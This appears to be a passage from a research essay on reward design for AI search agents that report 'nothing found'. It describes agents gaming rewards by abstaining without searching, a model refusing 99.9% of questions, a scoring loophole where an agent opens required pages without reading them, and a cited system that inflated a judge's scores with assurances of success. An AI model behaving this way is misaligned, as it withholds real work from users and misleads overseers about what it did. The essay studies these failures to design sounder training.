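Rewarding an agent for reporting "nothing found" gives it a reason to stop looking, because it can write those words without searching. The model that refused 99.9% of questions is an extreme case. Adding unanswerable questions to the training set doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues made 30% of the training questions unanswerable, a model with no earlier search training refused 52.2% of the test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. A model that had already learned to search refused only 1.8%, so it had hardly learned to abstain.

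Rewards for efficiency can push in the same direction. *SAAS* (2026) penalises unnecessary searches only when the final answer is fully correct, so the agent isn't punished for continuing to look. An empty result needs an exception, because the extra searches justify it. If the scoring counted a correct "no" as fully correct and treated those searches as unnecessary, the agent would learn to stop after the first search that finds nothing.

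A better approach starts with paired questions like those in the audit of novelty checks. In each pair, the relevant item is in the collection for one question and missing for the other. An agent that always reports "nothing found" is then right exactly half the time, and it can do better only by searching.

The second part is to score the search as well as the answer. With the weights from Flynt's test, an agent that never searches and always says "no" would average 0.15 on such pairs, compared with 1 for an agent that checks every required place and answers correctly. But those weights would make a poor training reward, because an agent could average 0.85 by opening every required page, ignoring the contents, and always saying "no". Multiplying the search and answer scores would reduce this to 0.5, because the agent would get credit for searching only when its answer was right.

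Researchers have tested parts of this approach separately. *Search Engines Never Say No* used paired questions but did not train a model. Flynt scored both the search and the answer on a balanced mix of present and absent items, but only to evaluate a finished model. The two studies that rewarded abstention did train models, and their small losses of accuracy suggest that the models kept searching when they could find the answer. But neither study used paired questions or scored whether the agent had checked a required set of sources. *KbSD* (2026) addresses the search path differently, by giving a copy of the model hints about the model's existing knowledge and the quality of the search results, then training the agent to imitate that copy's reasoning step by step.

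An agent rewarded for its written report could learn to claim that its search was more thorough than it was. Yang and colleagues cite a system that learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores from a language-model judge without making it more accurate. Software that counts the sources, queries and failures in the trace is harder to fool, so those counts should determine as much of the reward as possible.

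Both abstention methods reward a plain "I don't know", which is only part of a good report. To teach an agent to write bounded negatives, developers would also have to score the report's wording and penalize any negative that is broader than the trace supports.
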